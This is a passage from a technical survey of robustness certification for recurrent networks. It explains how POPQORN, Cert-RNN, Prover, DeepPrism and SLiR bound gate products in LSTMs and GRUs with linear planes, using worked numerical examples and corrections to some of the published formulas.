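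Ryou and colleagues note that the best bounding plane for these products has no closed-form solution. They count six unknowns in finding a lower plane for $\sigma(x)\cdot\tanh(y)$: the plane's three coefficients, the two coordinates of a point in the rectangle, and a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint. For a tanh whose range straddles zero, CROWN needs only a binary search for one number to find its bounding line.

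### From constants to planes

A pair of bounding planes always exists. A continuous function on a closed rectangle has a maximum and a minimum, and Ko and colleagues point out that horizontal planes at those two heights enclose the product. These bounds are crude, even for a plain product in which the gate's value $f$ is itself one of the variables. If $f$ lies in $[0.6,0.8]$ and the old cell state $c$ lies in $[0.8,1.2]$, constant bounds show only that $fc$ lies between 0.48 and 0.96.

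Replacing one factor with its lower bound and keeping the other as a variable gives a linear lower bound on the product. When $f$ is at least 0.6 and $c$ is at least 0.8, $fc$ is at least $0.6c$ and at least $0.8f$, because both factors are positive.

Planes that use both variables come from multiplying two quantities that cannot be negative. Because $f\ge0.6$ and $c\ge0.8$, the product $(f-0.6)(c-0.8)$ is at least zero, and expanding it gives $fc\ge0.6c+0.8f-0.48$. Each of the four ways of pairing the ends of the two ranges produces one such plane. With $f\in[f_l,f_u]$ and $c\in[c_l,c_u]$, they are

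$$\begin{aligned}
fc&\ge f_l\,c+c_l\,f-f_lc_l, & fc&\ge f_u\,c+c_u\,f-f_uc_u,\\
fc&\le f_u\,c+c_l\,f-f_uc_l, & fc&\le f_l\,c+c_u\,f-f_lc_u.
\end{aligned}$$

These are the McCormick planes, a standard tool in optimisation. Each one touches the surface $fc$ along two adjacent edges of the rectangle. The table shows how far below the product each lower bound lies in the example.

| Lower bound on $fc$ | Largest gap | Average gap over the rectangle |
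|---|---|---|
| Constant, $0.48$ | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Line in $f$, $0.8f$ | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Line in $c$, $0.6c$ | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| One McCormick plane, $0.6c+0.8f-0.48$ | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Average of the two lower McCormick planes, $0.7c+f-0.72$ | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Both lower McCormick planes, whichever is higher | 0.02 | 0.007 |

When both lower planes are used, the largest gap is a quarter of the product of the two ranges, here $\tfrac14\times0.2\times0.4=0.02$. It occurs at the centre of the rectangle, where the true product is 0.70 and both planes give 0.68. An optimisation solver can keep both planes as constraints, but back-substitution must replace each product with a single linear function. It can use only one plane or a weighted average of the two, which makes the largest gap two to four times as wide.

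In a gate, $f$ is the sigmoid of a pre-activation $x$, so a McCormick plane is still nonlinear in $x$. Replacing the sigmoid with a line that bounds it makes the result linear in $x$ and $y$, but with slack from both the plane and the line.

A plane fitted directly to $\sigma(x)\cdot y$ can avoid part of this loss. When $y$ ranges over $[-1,1]$, the average of $\sigma(x)\cdot y$ over the input rectangle is zero. The average height of a plane over a rectangle is its height at the centre, so the height of an upper plane at the centre is its average distance from the product.

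| Upper bound on $\sigma(x)\cdot y$, height at the centre | $x\in[-2,2]$ | $x\in[-6,6]$ |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| McCormick plane with CROWN's lines for the sigmoid | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Best single plane | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The two-stage method loses little tightness for the narrower range. For the wider one, the sigmoid's linear bounds are loose and the two-stage plane is a third higher than it needs to be. The best plane there is roughly $0.5y+0.5$, which does not depend on $x$. No upper plane can be lower at the centre, because its height there is the average of its heights at two opposite corners, where it must be at least as high as the surface.

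### POPQORN's search for the planes

Ko and colleagues write every plane as

$$\alpha x+\beta y+\kappa$$

and treat the choice of its three coefficients as a constrained optimisation problem, which they solve by gradient descent. The constraint is that the plane stays on its own side of the surface over the whole rectangle. They also derived versions of the LSTM bound with lines and with constants, for comparison with the planes.

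The search has to run many times because each hidden unit needs an upper and a lower plane for each of its three products at each time step. An LSTM with 32 units and 14 frames needs 2,688 planes. The rectangles also depend on the radius $\varepsilon$, so the algorithm must search again for every radius that the binary search tries. Ryou and colleagues criticise the method for the amount of computation it takes and for having no guarantee that it converges or finds the best plane.

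A suboptimal plane only loosens the certificate, but a plane that crosses the surface, even slightly, invalidates the proof. Raising an upper plane by its largest violation fixes this, but finding that violation requires an exact argument because a check on sample points can miss it. For $\sigma(x)\cdot y$, it is enough to check the edges where $y$ is at its minimum or maximum. For $\sigma(x)\cdot\tanh(y)$, the largest violation may also be inside the rectangle, at a point where the surface and the plane have the same slopes.

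### One LSTM step, backwards

Once the planes are in place, the LSTM recursion closely resembles the one for a vanilla RNN. The main difference is that two states connect one time step to the next, so the algorithm carries two rows of coefficients. Suppose it has worked its way back to time step $t$ and has an upper bound of the form

$$F_j\ \le\ v\,a^{(t)}+e\,c^{(t)}+\text{terms in later frames}+\text{const}.$$

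At the last time step, $v$ is row $j$ of $W^{Fa}$ and $e$ is zero, because the class scores depend only on the hidden state. Ko and colleagues work through this case in full for a sequence of one frame.

The hidden state is the product of the output gate and the tanh of the cell state, $a_r=\sigma(y^o_r)\tanh(c_r)$ for unit $r$. As with lines, the algorithm substitutes the upper plane where $v_r$ is positive and the lower plane where it is negative. Let $\alpha^{oc}$, $\beta^{oc}$ and $\kappa^{oc}$ hold the coefficients of the chosen planes. The output gate's pre-activation $y^o$ then has the coefficients $\lambda^o=v\odot\alpha^{oc}$, and the cell state has the coefficients

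$$u=e+v\odot\beta^{oc}.$$

This sum combines the cell state's effect through the current hidden state with its effect through the next time step. The two effects may have opposite signs and partly cancel, so the algorithm adds them before it checks the sign of $u$.

Next it expands the cell state, which is the sum of the forget product $\sigma(y^f)\odot c^{(t-1)}$ and the input product $\sigma(y^i)\odot\tanh(y^g)$. Both have the coefficient $u_r$, so its sign picks the planes for both. With $fc$ and $ig$ marking the two sets of planes, the new coefficients are

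$$\begin{aligned}
\lambda^f&=u\odot\alpha^{fc}, & e'&=u\odot\beta^{fc},\\
\lambda^i&=u\odot\alpha^{ig}, & \lambda^g&=u\odot\beta^{ig}.
\end{aligned}$$

The row $e'$ belongs to the old cell state $c^{(t-1)}$, and becomes $e$ when the recursion moves on to step $t-1$.

Four pre-activations remain, and all are affine functions of the same frame $x^{(t)}$ and the same previous hidden state $a^{(t-1)}$. Inserting their definitions and collecting terms gives

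$$w^{(t)}=\sum_{k\in\{i,f,g,o\}}\lambda^kW^{kx},\qquad v'=\sum_{k\in\{i,f,g,o\}}\lambda^kW^{ka}.$$

The row $w^{(t)}$ stays with the frame, as before, and $v'$ becomes the new $v$. The constants from this step add up to

$$\delta^{(t)}=v\,\kappa^{oc}+u\,(\kappa^{fc}+\kappa^{ig})+\sum_k\lambda^kb^k.$$

After the first frame, only the fixed initial states are left, with final coefficient rows $v^{(0)}$ and $e^{(0)}$, and Hölder's inequality gives

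$$\gamma_j^U=v^{(0)}a^{(0)}+e^{(0)}c^{(0)}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(w^{(t)}x_0^{(t)}+\varepsilon\,\|w^{(t)}\|_q+\delta^{(t)}\right)+b_j^F.$$

The lower bound follows from the same changes as in a vanilla RNN.

The algorithm needs ranges for a plane's two variables before it can draw the plane, so it must compute the ranges in order. At time step $t$, it first bounds the four gate pre-activations by separate runs of back-substitution. It then draws the planes for the forget and input products and uses them to bound the cell state. It needs the cell state's range to draw the planes for the output product. The algorithm therefore computes five ranges per hidden unit, compared with one for a vanilla RNN, and each backward step multiplies by four times as many matrices. Together, these require about twenty times the matrix arithmetic of a vanilla RNN with the same number of units, excluding any search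 for planes.

### A cell with two hidden units

Ryou and colleagues illustrate the sign rule with a small example. The cell's input is a single number $x$ in $[-1.2,1.2]$, and its old cell state is zero, so the forget product is zero. All the gate pre-activations equal $x$ in the first hidden unit and $1+0.5x$ in the second. The second class is correct, so the verifier has to prove that $a_2-a_1$ is positive.

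Since it wants a lower bound, positive coefficients now take lower planes and negative ones take upper planes.

| Value to replace | Its coefficient | Plane substituted |
|---|---|---|
| $a_2$ | $+1$ | lower: $0.04\,y^o_2+0.46\,c_2+0.01$ |
| $a_1$ | $-1$ | upper: $-0.09\,y^o_1+0.66\,c_1+0.14$ |
| $c_2$ | $+0.46$ | lower: $0.07\,y^i_2+0.27\,y^g_2+0.09$ |
| $c_1$ | $-0.66$ | upper: $-0.04\,y^i_1+0.38\,y^g_1+0.25$ |

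After these substitutions, the first unit's three pre-activations have coefficients of about 0.09, 0.03 and −0.25. All three pre-activations equal $x$, so their terms sum to only $-0.13x$. The second unit contributes $0.20(1+0.5x)$. Adding the constants gives a lower bound of roughly $-0.04x-0.06$, which falls to about −0.1 at $x=1.2$.

The proof therefore fails, although evaluating the cell shows that $a_2-a_1$ never drops below about 0.10. The whole shortfall comes from the planes, and Ryou and colleagues use the example to motivate Prover's method of adjusting its planes to the property it has to prove. Back-substitution still improves the bound considerably, since bounding each of the six pre-activation terms separately, without combining their coefficients, would have given about −0.6.

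### How slack builds up in the cell state

The cell state's range is one side of the forget product's rectangle, so a wider range makes the bounding planes looser. With a forget gate between 0.3 and 0.7, the largest gap between a McCormick plane and the product is 0.2 for a cell state in $[-1,1]$ and 0.6 for one in $[-3,3]$. The equations of an LSTM let the range grow at every step, although in a trained network the forget gates may keep it small.

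The forget gate also determines how long earlier slack lasts. In a McCormick plane, the coefficient of the old cell state is $f_l$ or $f_u$, both below 1, so slack from an earlier step shrinks by that factor each time it passes through the forget product. After 14 steps, less than a thousandth of it remains if the factor is 0.6, but almost half remains if the factor is 0.95. An LSTM that has learned to hold information over a long sequence keeps its forget gates near 1, which also preserves the slack in its bounds. Slack can also travel through the hidden state and the gate weights, and the equations don't force it to shrink there.

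### The GRU

Ko and colleagues' bound for a GRU has the same form as their bound for an LSTM, but without the term in $c^{(0)}$. The new state is the sum of two products, $(1-z^{(t)})\odot n^{(t)}$ and $z^{(t)}\odot a^{(t-1)}$. Because $1-\sigma(y)=\sigma(-y)$, the first product is $\sigma(-y^z)\cdot\tanh(y^n)$, where $y^z$ and $y^n$ are the pre-activations of the update gate and the proposed new state. The second is $\sigma(y^z)\cdot a^{(t-1)}$. Both have the same form as products in an LSTM, so the same bounding planes work.

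Starting from a coefficient row $v$ on $a^{(t)}$, the sign of $v_r$ selects upper or lower planes for both products of unit $r$. With $zn$ and $za$ as labels for the two sets of planes, the substitution produces

$$\lambda^z=v\odot(\alpha^{zn}+\alpha^{za}),\qquad \lambda^n=v\odot\beta^{zn},$$

along with the coefficients $v\odot\beta^{za}$ on the old state. The update gate appears in both products, which is why $\lambda^z$ has two parts.

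The reset gate's product sits inside the tanh, so the algorithm reaches it only after replacing the tanh by a plane. In the equations given earlier, the reset gate multiplies $q=W^{na}a^{(t-1)}+b^{na}$, and

$$y^n=W^{nx}x^{(t)}+b^{nx}+\sigma(y^r)\odot q.$$

The sign of $\lambda^n_r$ picks the plane for this third product. If the planes have slopes $\alpha^{rq}$ in $y^r$ and $\beta^{rq}$ in $q$, then $\lambda^r=\lambda^n\odot\alpha^{rq}$ and $\lambda^q=\lambda^n\odot\beta^{rq}$. Everything left is affine in the frame and the old state:

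$$\begin{aligned}
w^{(t)}&=\lambda^zW^{zx}+\lambda^rW^{rx}+\lambda^nW^{nx},\\
v'&=v\odot\beta^{za}+\lambda^zW^{za}+\lambda^rW^{ra}+\lambda^qW^{na}.
\end{aligned}$$

Because the products are nested, the algorithm must also compute the ranges in a fixed order. It first bounds $y^r$, $y^z$ and $q$, then draws the planes for the reset product, uses them to bound $y^n$, and finally draws the planes for $(1-z)\odot n$. Loose planes for the reset product widen the range of $y^n$, which loosens the planes for $(1-z)\odot n$ in the same time step.

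For GRUs that apply the reset gate before the matrix multiplication, the proposed state contains $W^{na}(\sigma(y^r)\odot a^{(t-1)})$. The derivation changes only in that the algorithm first multiplies $\lambda^n$ by $W^{na}$, then chooses the planes by the signs of the resulting row. This order may give tighter bounds, because opposing effects of one product on different units cancel before the algorithm replaces that product with a plane. The second factor is also an entry of the old state, which lies in $[-1,1]$ if the network starts from zero, whereas $q$ can be much larger when the weights are large. The two versions compute different functions from the same weights, so a certificate for one does not apply to the other. PyTorch's built-in GRU applies the reset gate after the multiplication.

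In a GRU, the previous state $a^{(t-1)}$ stays within $[-1,1]$, so the gap between $z\cdot a^{(t-1)}$ and its McCormick planes never exceeds 0.5, however long the sequence. The product of an LSTM's forget gate and previous cell state has no such limit on its gap, because the cell state isn't confined to a fixed interval.

### What separate planes lose

The GRU's two update products share a gate $z$, and bounding them separately can ignore this. Suppose $z$ lies in $[0.3,0.7]$ and the proposed state and the old state both equal 1. The new state is then $(1-z)+z=1$ for every $z$. Constant bounds put each product between 0.3 and 0.7 and their sum between 0.6 and 1.4, as if the gate could be 0.7 in one product and 0.3 in the other.

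Linear bounds recover almost all of this loss, because $\sigma(y^z)$ and $\sigma(-y^z)$ are functions of the same $y^z$. Their upper lines have equal and opposite slopes, which cancel in $\lambda^z$. CROWN's lines bound their sum between 0.994 and 1.006.

The cancellation is less reliable when the states vary too. Let $n$ and the old state $a$ each range over $[-1,1]$, with $z$ still in $[0.3,0.7]$. The new state can't exceed 1, since it is a weighted average of $n$ and $a$. McCormick's construction offers two upper planes for each product:

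$$\begin{aligned}
(1-z)\,n&\le0.3n-z+0.7, & (1-z)\,n&\le0.7n+z-0.3,\\
z\,a&\le0.3a+z-0.3, & z\,a&\le0.7a-z+0.7.
\end{aligned}$$

Adding the two planes on the left gives $0.3n+0.3a+0.4$, whose maximum is exactly 1. Any other pairing of a plane for $(1-z)n$ with a plane for $za$ gives a maximum of 1.8. All four planes have the same average distance from their products, so a search that minimizes this distance for each plane does not favor the pair on the left. The best pair also depends on the rest of the network, and in other cases the pair on the left would be a poor choice.

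Rewriting the new state as $n+z\odot(a-n)$ also avoids the problem, since this form contains only one product with the update gate. If $n$ and $a$ are both 1, $a-n$ is zero and the result is exact. This form requires an extra range for $a-n$ and a separate pair of lines for the tanh in $n$.

A related loss occurs within a single product, because its plane has to hold over the whole rectangle even if the two variables depend on the same inputs and can only reach a small part of it. In Ryou and colleagues' cell, the input gate and the cell gate of the first unit both have pre-activation $x$, so the cell state is $\sigma(x)\tanh(x)$ and lies between about −0.21 and 0.64. The rectangle also includes the corner where the input gate's pre-activation is 1.2 and the cell gate's is −1.2. No input reaches this corner, but including it lowers the bottom of the range to −0.64.

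A tilted plane does no better on this range. Reversing the sign of $y^g$ in the upper plane from the table gives the matching lower plane, $0.04\,y^i+0.38\,y^g-0.25$. Setting both pre-activations to $x$ gives $0.42x-0.25$, whose minimum is about −0.75, below the constant bound. A plane that fits well on average can thus be worse than a constant at the end of a range, so a verifier benefits from computing both and keeping the tighter bound.

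*Cert-RNN*, by Du, Ji and colleagues, attributes POPQORN's loose bounds to interval arithmetic that ignores dependencies between variables. This is true of the rectangles, but back-substitution preserves some dependence by combining all the gates' coefficients on the same frame and the same hidden state.

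## Tighter bounding planes for the gates

POPQORN runs a separate gradient search for every bounding plane. A plane that fits its product well can still be a poor choice for the network as a whole. Cert-RNN replaces the search with formulas. Prover solves a small linear program for each plane, then adjusts the planes to the property it has to prove. DeepPrism keeps most of Prover's procedure but measures the quality of a plane differently.

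### Shared error terms and parallel planes

Cert-RNN represents the values a network can take as a zonotope. It writes each neuron's value as a centre plus a weighted sum of error terms,

$$z=\alpha_0+\sum_i\alpha_i\epsilon_i,\qquad \epsilon_i\in[-1,1],$$

and all neurons share the same error terms. At the start there is one for every input number that the attacker may change. The range of $z$ is $\alpha_0\pm\sum_i|\alpha_i|$. Affine maps act directly on the coefficients and lose nothing, and if two neurons depend on an input in the same way, its coefficient cancels when the network subtracts one from the other.

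A gate product adds a new error term. Cert-RNN encloses the product between two parallel planes, $\alpha x+\beta y+C_1$ and $\alpha x+\beta y+C_2$, and writes the result as

$$\alpha x+\beta y+\frac{C_1+C_2}{2}+\frac{C_2-C_1}{2}\,\epsilon_{\text{new}}.$$

The new term represents where the product lies between the planes. Its coefficient is half the vertical distance between them, and Du and colleagues choose the planes that minimize it.

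A zonotope moves forward through the sequence, so the verifier can read off each range without running back-substitution again. However, it must carry every error term to the end, and the number of terms grows at each time step. For an LSTM with $s$ hidden units, the arithmetic still grows roughly as $T^2s^3$. A zonotope also requires the upper and lower planes to be parallel. Back-substitution can give them different slopes, because the sign of a coefficient determines which plane it uses.

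For tanh on a range $[l,u]$, both of Cert-RNN's bounding lines have the slope $a$ of the chord joining the curve's points at $l$ and $u$. They touch the curve at $\pm\operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1-a}$, or at the end of the range if that point falls outside it. DeepZ, an earlier zonotope verifier for feed-forward networks, uses the smaller of the curve's slopes at $l$ and $u$. On $[-1,1]$, the new error term has a coefficient of 0.08 with Cert-RNN's lines and 0.34 with DeepZ's.

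But a smaller error term doesn't guarantee a smaller range. DeepZ's lines pass through the ends of the curve, so they give exactly the range from $\tanh(l)$ to $\tanh(u)$. Cert-RNN's steeper upper line reaches 0.84 at $x=1$, where tanh is only 0.76. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the new error term isn't the ideal measure of a zonotope.

Their worked example, a vanilla RNN with two hidden tanh units that reads one frame, shows the same effect. Each hidden unit determines the score of one class. The first unit's pre-activation lies in $[-4,0]$, so its tanh lies between −1.00 and 0, but Cert-RNN's lines allow values down to −1.54.

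The printed calculation also mistakenly omits the shift of the centre, $(C_1+C_2)/2$, as does the paper's general formula. The resulting bounds on the second class's score are 0.99 and 1.37, but its true range is 1.76 to 2.00. Restoring the shift gives bounds of 1.76 to 2.14 for the second class and −1.54 to 0 for the first, so the example still certifies the second class. However, code that followed the printed formula could issue false certificates.

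Du and colleagues give two ways to enclose a gate product. The coarse one first bounds the sigmoid and the tanh separately, then multiplies. Let the gate's value $s$ have midpoint $s_m$ and half-width $\rho_s$, and let the tanh's value $t$ have midpoint $t_m$ and half-width $\rho_t$. Since $(s-s_m)(t-t_m)$ can't leave the interval $\pm\rho_s\rho_t$,

$$t_m s+s_m t-s_mt_m-\rho_s\rho_t\ \le\ st\ \le\ t_m s+s_m t-s_mt_m+\rho_s\rho_t.$$

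The lower plane is the average of the two lower McCormick planes, and the upper plane is the average of the two upper ones.

No two parallel bounding planes can be closer together than the coarse method's. Adding the product's values at two opposite corners of the rectangle and subtracting its values at the other two gives $(s_u-s_l)(t_u-t_l)$, where $l$ and $u$ mark the ends of each range. Subtracting the lower plane from the product leaves this result unchanged and puts every corner value between zero and the distance between the planes, so the result is at most twice that distance. The planes must therefore be at least $(s_u-s_l)(t_u-t_l)/2$ apart, which is the distance the coarse method achieves.

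The coarse method is still loose because it adds three error terms for each $\sigma(x)\cdot\tanh(y)$: one for the sigmoid, one for the tanh and one for their product. For $\sigma(x)\cdot y$ it adds two. The fine method encloses the whole expression at once and adds only one. It needs formulas for nine cases of $\sigma(x)\cdot\tanh(y)$, depending on the ranges of $x$ and $y$, but only three for $\sigma(x)\cdot y$, because the sigmoid is never negative and the case depends only on the range of $y$. The corner argument applies here too, so the fine method can't shrink the product's own error term below the same limit, and its advantage comes from avoiding the extra terms. On nine LSTMs that classified digits from pen strokes, the fine method's average certified radius was between 25% and 81% larger than the coarse method's.

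Neither method uses all the information the zonotope contains about the two variables. Before enclosing a product, Cert-RNN enlarges the set of possible pairs $(x,y)$ to the rectangle around it, including corners that no input reaches, so at this step it ignores dependencies between variables, as POPQORN does.

### A linear program and an exact shift

Prover returns to back-substitution, so it can choose the two planes independently. To find a lower plane $Ax+By+C$ for $\sigma(x)\cdot\tanh(y)$, it draws 100 random points from the rectangle and evaluates the product at each. It then solves a linear program for $A$, $B$ and $C$ that minimizes the total gap between the product and the plane, while keeping the plane at or below the product at every sampled point.

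The plane may still cross the surface between those points. Ryou and colleagues correct this by computing the smallest value over the whole rectangle of

$$F(x,y)=\sigma(x)\tanh(y)-(Ax+By+C)$$

and adding it to $C$. If the plane rises 0.02 above the product somewhere, the smallest value of $F$ is −0.02 and the plane moves down by 0.02.

The smallest value must occur at a corner, at a point on an edge where $F$ is flat along that edge, or at an interior point where both partial derivatives vanish. With $s=\sigma(x)$ and $t=\tanh(y)$, the derivatives vanish when

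$$s(1-s)\,t=A,\qquad s(1-t^2)=B.$$

Eliminating $t$ leaves an equation in $s$ alone,

$$s^4-(2+B)s^3+(1+2B)s^2-Bs-A^2=0,$$

which has at most four solutions. On an edge where $x$ is fixed, the second condition gives $t=\pm\sqrt{1-B/s}$. On an edge where $y$ is fixed, the first condition is a quadratic equation in $s$. That makes at most four interior points, eight edge points and four corners, so Prover only has to evaluate $F$ at 16 points. For $\sigma(x)\cdot y$ the surface is a saddle everywhere, which rules out a minimum in the interior, and eight points are enough.

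The number of samples therefore affects how tight the plane is but not whether it is valid. With more samples, the plane approaches the one with the smallest volume between it and the product. Rounding errors can make the computed shift inexact, so a strict implementation would also need a small margin.

The product's values at the sampled points are fixed, so the program maximizes the plane's average height at those points. That average equals the plane's height at the mean of the points, which is close to the centre of the rectangle when the sample is large. The best lower plane is therefore the valid plane highest at the centre.

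### Fitting the planes to the property

The plane that is highest at the centre may still be the wrong one for the proof. In the two-unit cell from the previous section, the best individual planes give a lower bound of about −0.10 on $a_2-a_1$, which is too low to prove that the difference is positive.

Ryou and colleagues print this bound as −0.11 because they omit the constant $+0.01$ from the lower plane for $a_2$. One intermediate line also has the constant −0.10 where the planes give −0.25. With −0.10, the bound would be positive and the example would need no refinement.

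Prover's refinement starts with five candidate planes for each bound, which are the original plane and four new ones. To get the new ones, it cuts the rectangle into two triangles along one diagonal and into two more along the other, then solves a linear program for each triangle using samples from it. Sampling from a triangle makes the plane as high as possible at that triangle's centre instead of the rectangle's. Prover then shifts each candidate so that it lies below the product over the whole rectangle.

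For the lower bound on $a_2$, the five programs produce only two different planes:

$$\text{A: }\ 0.04\,y^o_2+0.46\,c_2+0.01,\qquad \text{B: }\ 0.13\,y^o_2+0.63\,c_2-0.17.$$

The output gate's pre-activation $y^o_2$ ranges from 0.4 to 1.6 and the cell state $c_2$ from 0.23 to 0.77. (The paper gives the cell state's range as −0.79 to 0.62, but the cell state can exceed 0.62.) The table compares the planes with the product, and its last column shows the bound on $a_2-a_1$ with all other planes unchanged.

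| Lower plane for $a_2$ | Height where both variables are smallest | Height at the centre | Height where both are largest | Lower bound on $a_2-a_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.43 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.52 | −0.12 |
| Half A, half B | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.48 | −0.07 |
| The product itself | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.54 | |

The two planes are almost equally high at the centre, where A reaches 0.280 and B 0.275. As $x$ rises, the bound on $a_2-a_1$ falls with A and rises with B, so it is worst at $x=1.2$ with A and at $x=-1.2$ with B. The equal mixture is almost flat in $x$, so its worst case is better than that of either plane alone. We could not have predicted this from how well each plane fits this one product, because the bound also depends on how $a_1$ varies with the same $x$.

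Prover finds the mixture by gradient descent. Each candidate $LB^k$ gets a weight $\lambda_k$, and the lower plane becomes

$$LB=\sum_{k=0}^{4}\lambda_k\,LB^k,\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{e^{\theta_k}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}.$$

This formula for the weights, called the softmax, keeps them positive and makes them sum to 1, whatever the values of $\theta_k$. If every candidate is at most $h$ at some point of the rectangle, where $h$ is the product's value, then

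$$\sum_k\lambda_k\,LB^k\ \le\ \sum_k\lambda_k\,h\ =\ h.$$

Any mixture is therefore a valid lower plane, and the same argument holds for upper planes with the inequality reversed. So the bound remains sound even if the descent finds a poor mixture.

The algorithm starts from random values of $\theta_k$. In each round, it runs back-substitution with the current mixtures, computes the lower bound on the margin over one rival class, and changes all the $\theta_k$ in the direction that raises this bound. It stops as soon as the bound is positive, or after 100 rounds if it never is. The algorithm runs separately for each rival class, with separate weights. An LSTM with 32 units and 14 frames has 2,688 planes, which require 13,440 weights per rival class.

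In the one-cell example, the descent puts 69% of the weight on B and 31% on A. It also adjusts the planes for the other products. Ryou and colleagues report that the lower bound then rises to 0.01, just enough for a proof. They print the candidates for only one product, so readers can't check that bound.

This is a form of abstraction refinement, in which a verifier that fails to prove a property improves its approximation and tries again. Prover isn't guaranteed to find the best mixture, because the weights at one time step multiply those at another and the descent can stop at a worse one. It also draws all the candidate planes before the descent begins, so a better mixture at an early time step tightens the final bound but doesn't shrink the rectangles used to draw the later planes.

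Prover mixes fixed planes instead of tilting them freely because a new tilt needs a new shift. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, identify this as the general obstacle to optimising bounds that start from samples. Their verifier SLiR, built for feed-forward networks, recomputes the shift for every slope it tries. For an activation function $f$ on $[l,u]$, the upper line with slope $m$ has the intercept

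$$b(m)=\max_{x\in[l,u]}\bigl(f(x)-mx\bigr).$$

For tanh and the sigmoid, a formula gives the few points where the maximum can occur. For functions without such a formula, SLiR first encloses the curve between piecewise linear functions and computes the shift from those. Kern and colleagues also had to restrict the slopes, because many slopes give a valid line that is worse than some other line across the whole range. Without the restriction, the first step of the descent made the bounds much worse.

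The same idea could work for gate products, because Prover's 16 points give the correct shift for any tilt. A verifier could then optimise $A$ and $B$ directly, but it would have to solve the fourth-degree equation again in every round. It is unclear how much this would help. In the one-cell example, shifting the equal mixture of A and B until it touched the product would raise it by less than 0.01.

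### Certifying speech from the raw recording

Ryou and colleagues also certified classifiers of spoken words. Such a classifier first converts short pieces of the recording into frames that list how much energy the sound has in different frequency bands. The attacker changes the recording itself, so the verifier has to bound this conversion as well as the LSTM.

The threat model lets every sample of the recording change by up to $\varepsilon$, measured in decibels relative to the loudest sample. At −90 dB, a sample can change by about 1/32,000 of the loudest amplitude, and at −70 dB by about 1/3,200.

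The conversion has four stages.

1. A matrix multiplication boosts the high frequencies, fades out the ends of each piece of sound and applies the Fourier transform, with the real and imaginary parts in separate entries.
2. The classifier squares each entry.
3. A second matrix adds the squares and groups the frequencies into bands that imitate human hearing.
4. The classifier takes the logarithm of each band's energy.

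Linear bounds pass through both matrices exactly, so Prover needs new bounds only for the square and the logarithm. For an entry $y$ in $[l,u]$, it uses

$$(l+u)\,y-\left(\frac{l+u}{2}\right)^2\ \le\ y^2\ \le\ (l+u)\,y-lu.$$

The upper line is the chord, and the lower line is the tangent at the midpoint. Each is within $(u-l)^2/4$ of the curve.

The lower line can fall below zero even though a square cannot, and this is a problem because the logarithm two stages later accepts only positive numbers. On $[1,5]$, for example, the line is $6y-9$, which equals −3 at $y=1$. Prover then moves the point of contact until the line is just above zero at the end of the range nearest zero, which here gives about $4y-4$. If the range of $y$ includes zero, Prover uses the constant 0 as the lower line. The logarithm still has a finite lower bound in that case, as long as some other frequency in the same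 band has positive energy.

For the logarithm of an energy $e$ in $[l,u]$, the chord is the lower line. The upper line is the tangent at the midpoint $m=(l+u)/2$,

$$\log e\ \le\ \frac{e}{m}-1+\log m.$$

Ryou and colleagues describe this upper line as parallel to the chord, but their formula correctly uses the slope of the tangent. On $[1,3]$, a line through the curve's midpoint with the chord's slope would pass slightly below the logarithm at $e=1.8$, so it wouldn't be an upper bound.

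They measured how much these lines contribute by replacing them with plain intervals while keeping the planes in the LSTM. They ran this test on 100 correctly classified recordings of spoken digits, without the gradient descent. The number certified fell from 86 to 61 at −90 dB and from 70 to 20 at −80 dB. A large part of Prover's success on speech thus comes from how it bounds two simple curves outside the recurrent network.

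Part of the reason may be that the frames overlap. Each frame in this experiment covers 256 samples and the next one starts 200 samples later, so neighbouring frames share 56 samples. With linear bounds, back-substitution continues to the recording itself and adds up a shared sample's effects through both frames. Interval bounds treat the frames as independent, which allows a shared sample to have a different value in each frame.

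### Fitting both planes at once

Prover solves for the upper and lower planes separately. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, argue that this ignores the relationship between the planes and makes the bounds looser. Their verifier, DeepPrism, chooses both planes in a single linear program. The planes form the top and bottom of a solid over the rectangle, and the program minimises a weighted sum of the solid's volume and a stand-in for its surface area.

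The volume gives no reason to treat the planes together. With $U$ for the upper plane, $L$ for the lower plane and $h$ for the product, it is

$$\int(U-L)=\int(U-h)+\int(h-L).$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the two quantities that Prover minimises. The requirement that $U$ stays above $h$ is independent of the requirement on $L$, so minimising the volume gives the same planes as solving Prover's two problems separately.

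In practice, the two methods differ slightly because DeepPrism computes the volume from the planes' heights at the exact centre of the rectangle, while Prover in effect uses the mean of its sampled points. With 100 random points, the mean is typically off-centre by about 3% of the rectangle's width in each direction. DeepPrism avoids this noise, but it still checks the planes against the product only at sampled points and still needs Prover's shift afterwards.

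The surface area doesn't connect the planes either. The four sides of the solid depend only on its height at the centre, just as the volume does. The area of the top is the area of the rectangle times $\sqrt{1+A^2+B^2}$, where $A$ and $B$ are the slopes of the upper plane, and the bottom depends in the same way on the lower plane. Since square roots don't fit into a linear program, Lin and colleagues replace these two areas with a sum of height differences between each plane's corners and its centre. For a plane over a rectangle with sides $\Delta_x$ and $\Delta_y$, the four differences add up to

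$$2\max\bigl(|A|\Delta_x,\ |B|\Delta_y\bigr).$$

The whole objective thus splits into one problem for each plane. What DeepPrism adds to Prover is a penalty on steep planes.

Such a penalty can be useful because, when two planes are equally high at the centre, the flatter one usually gives a narrower range for the product, and that range determines the rectangle for the next operation. In the one-cell example, a tilted plane gave a looser lower bound on the cell state than a constant did.

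The height at the centre has weight $\alpha$ and the corner differences have weight $1-\alpha$, so $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Lin and colleagues tried values in steps of 0.001 and kept 0.674, which gave the largest average bound on the margin. They read this as a slight preference for volume. Any weight gives valid planes after the shift, so the choice affects only tightness.

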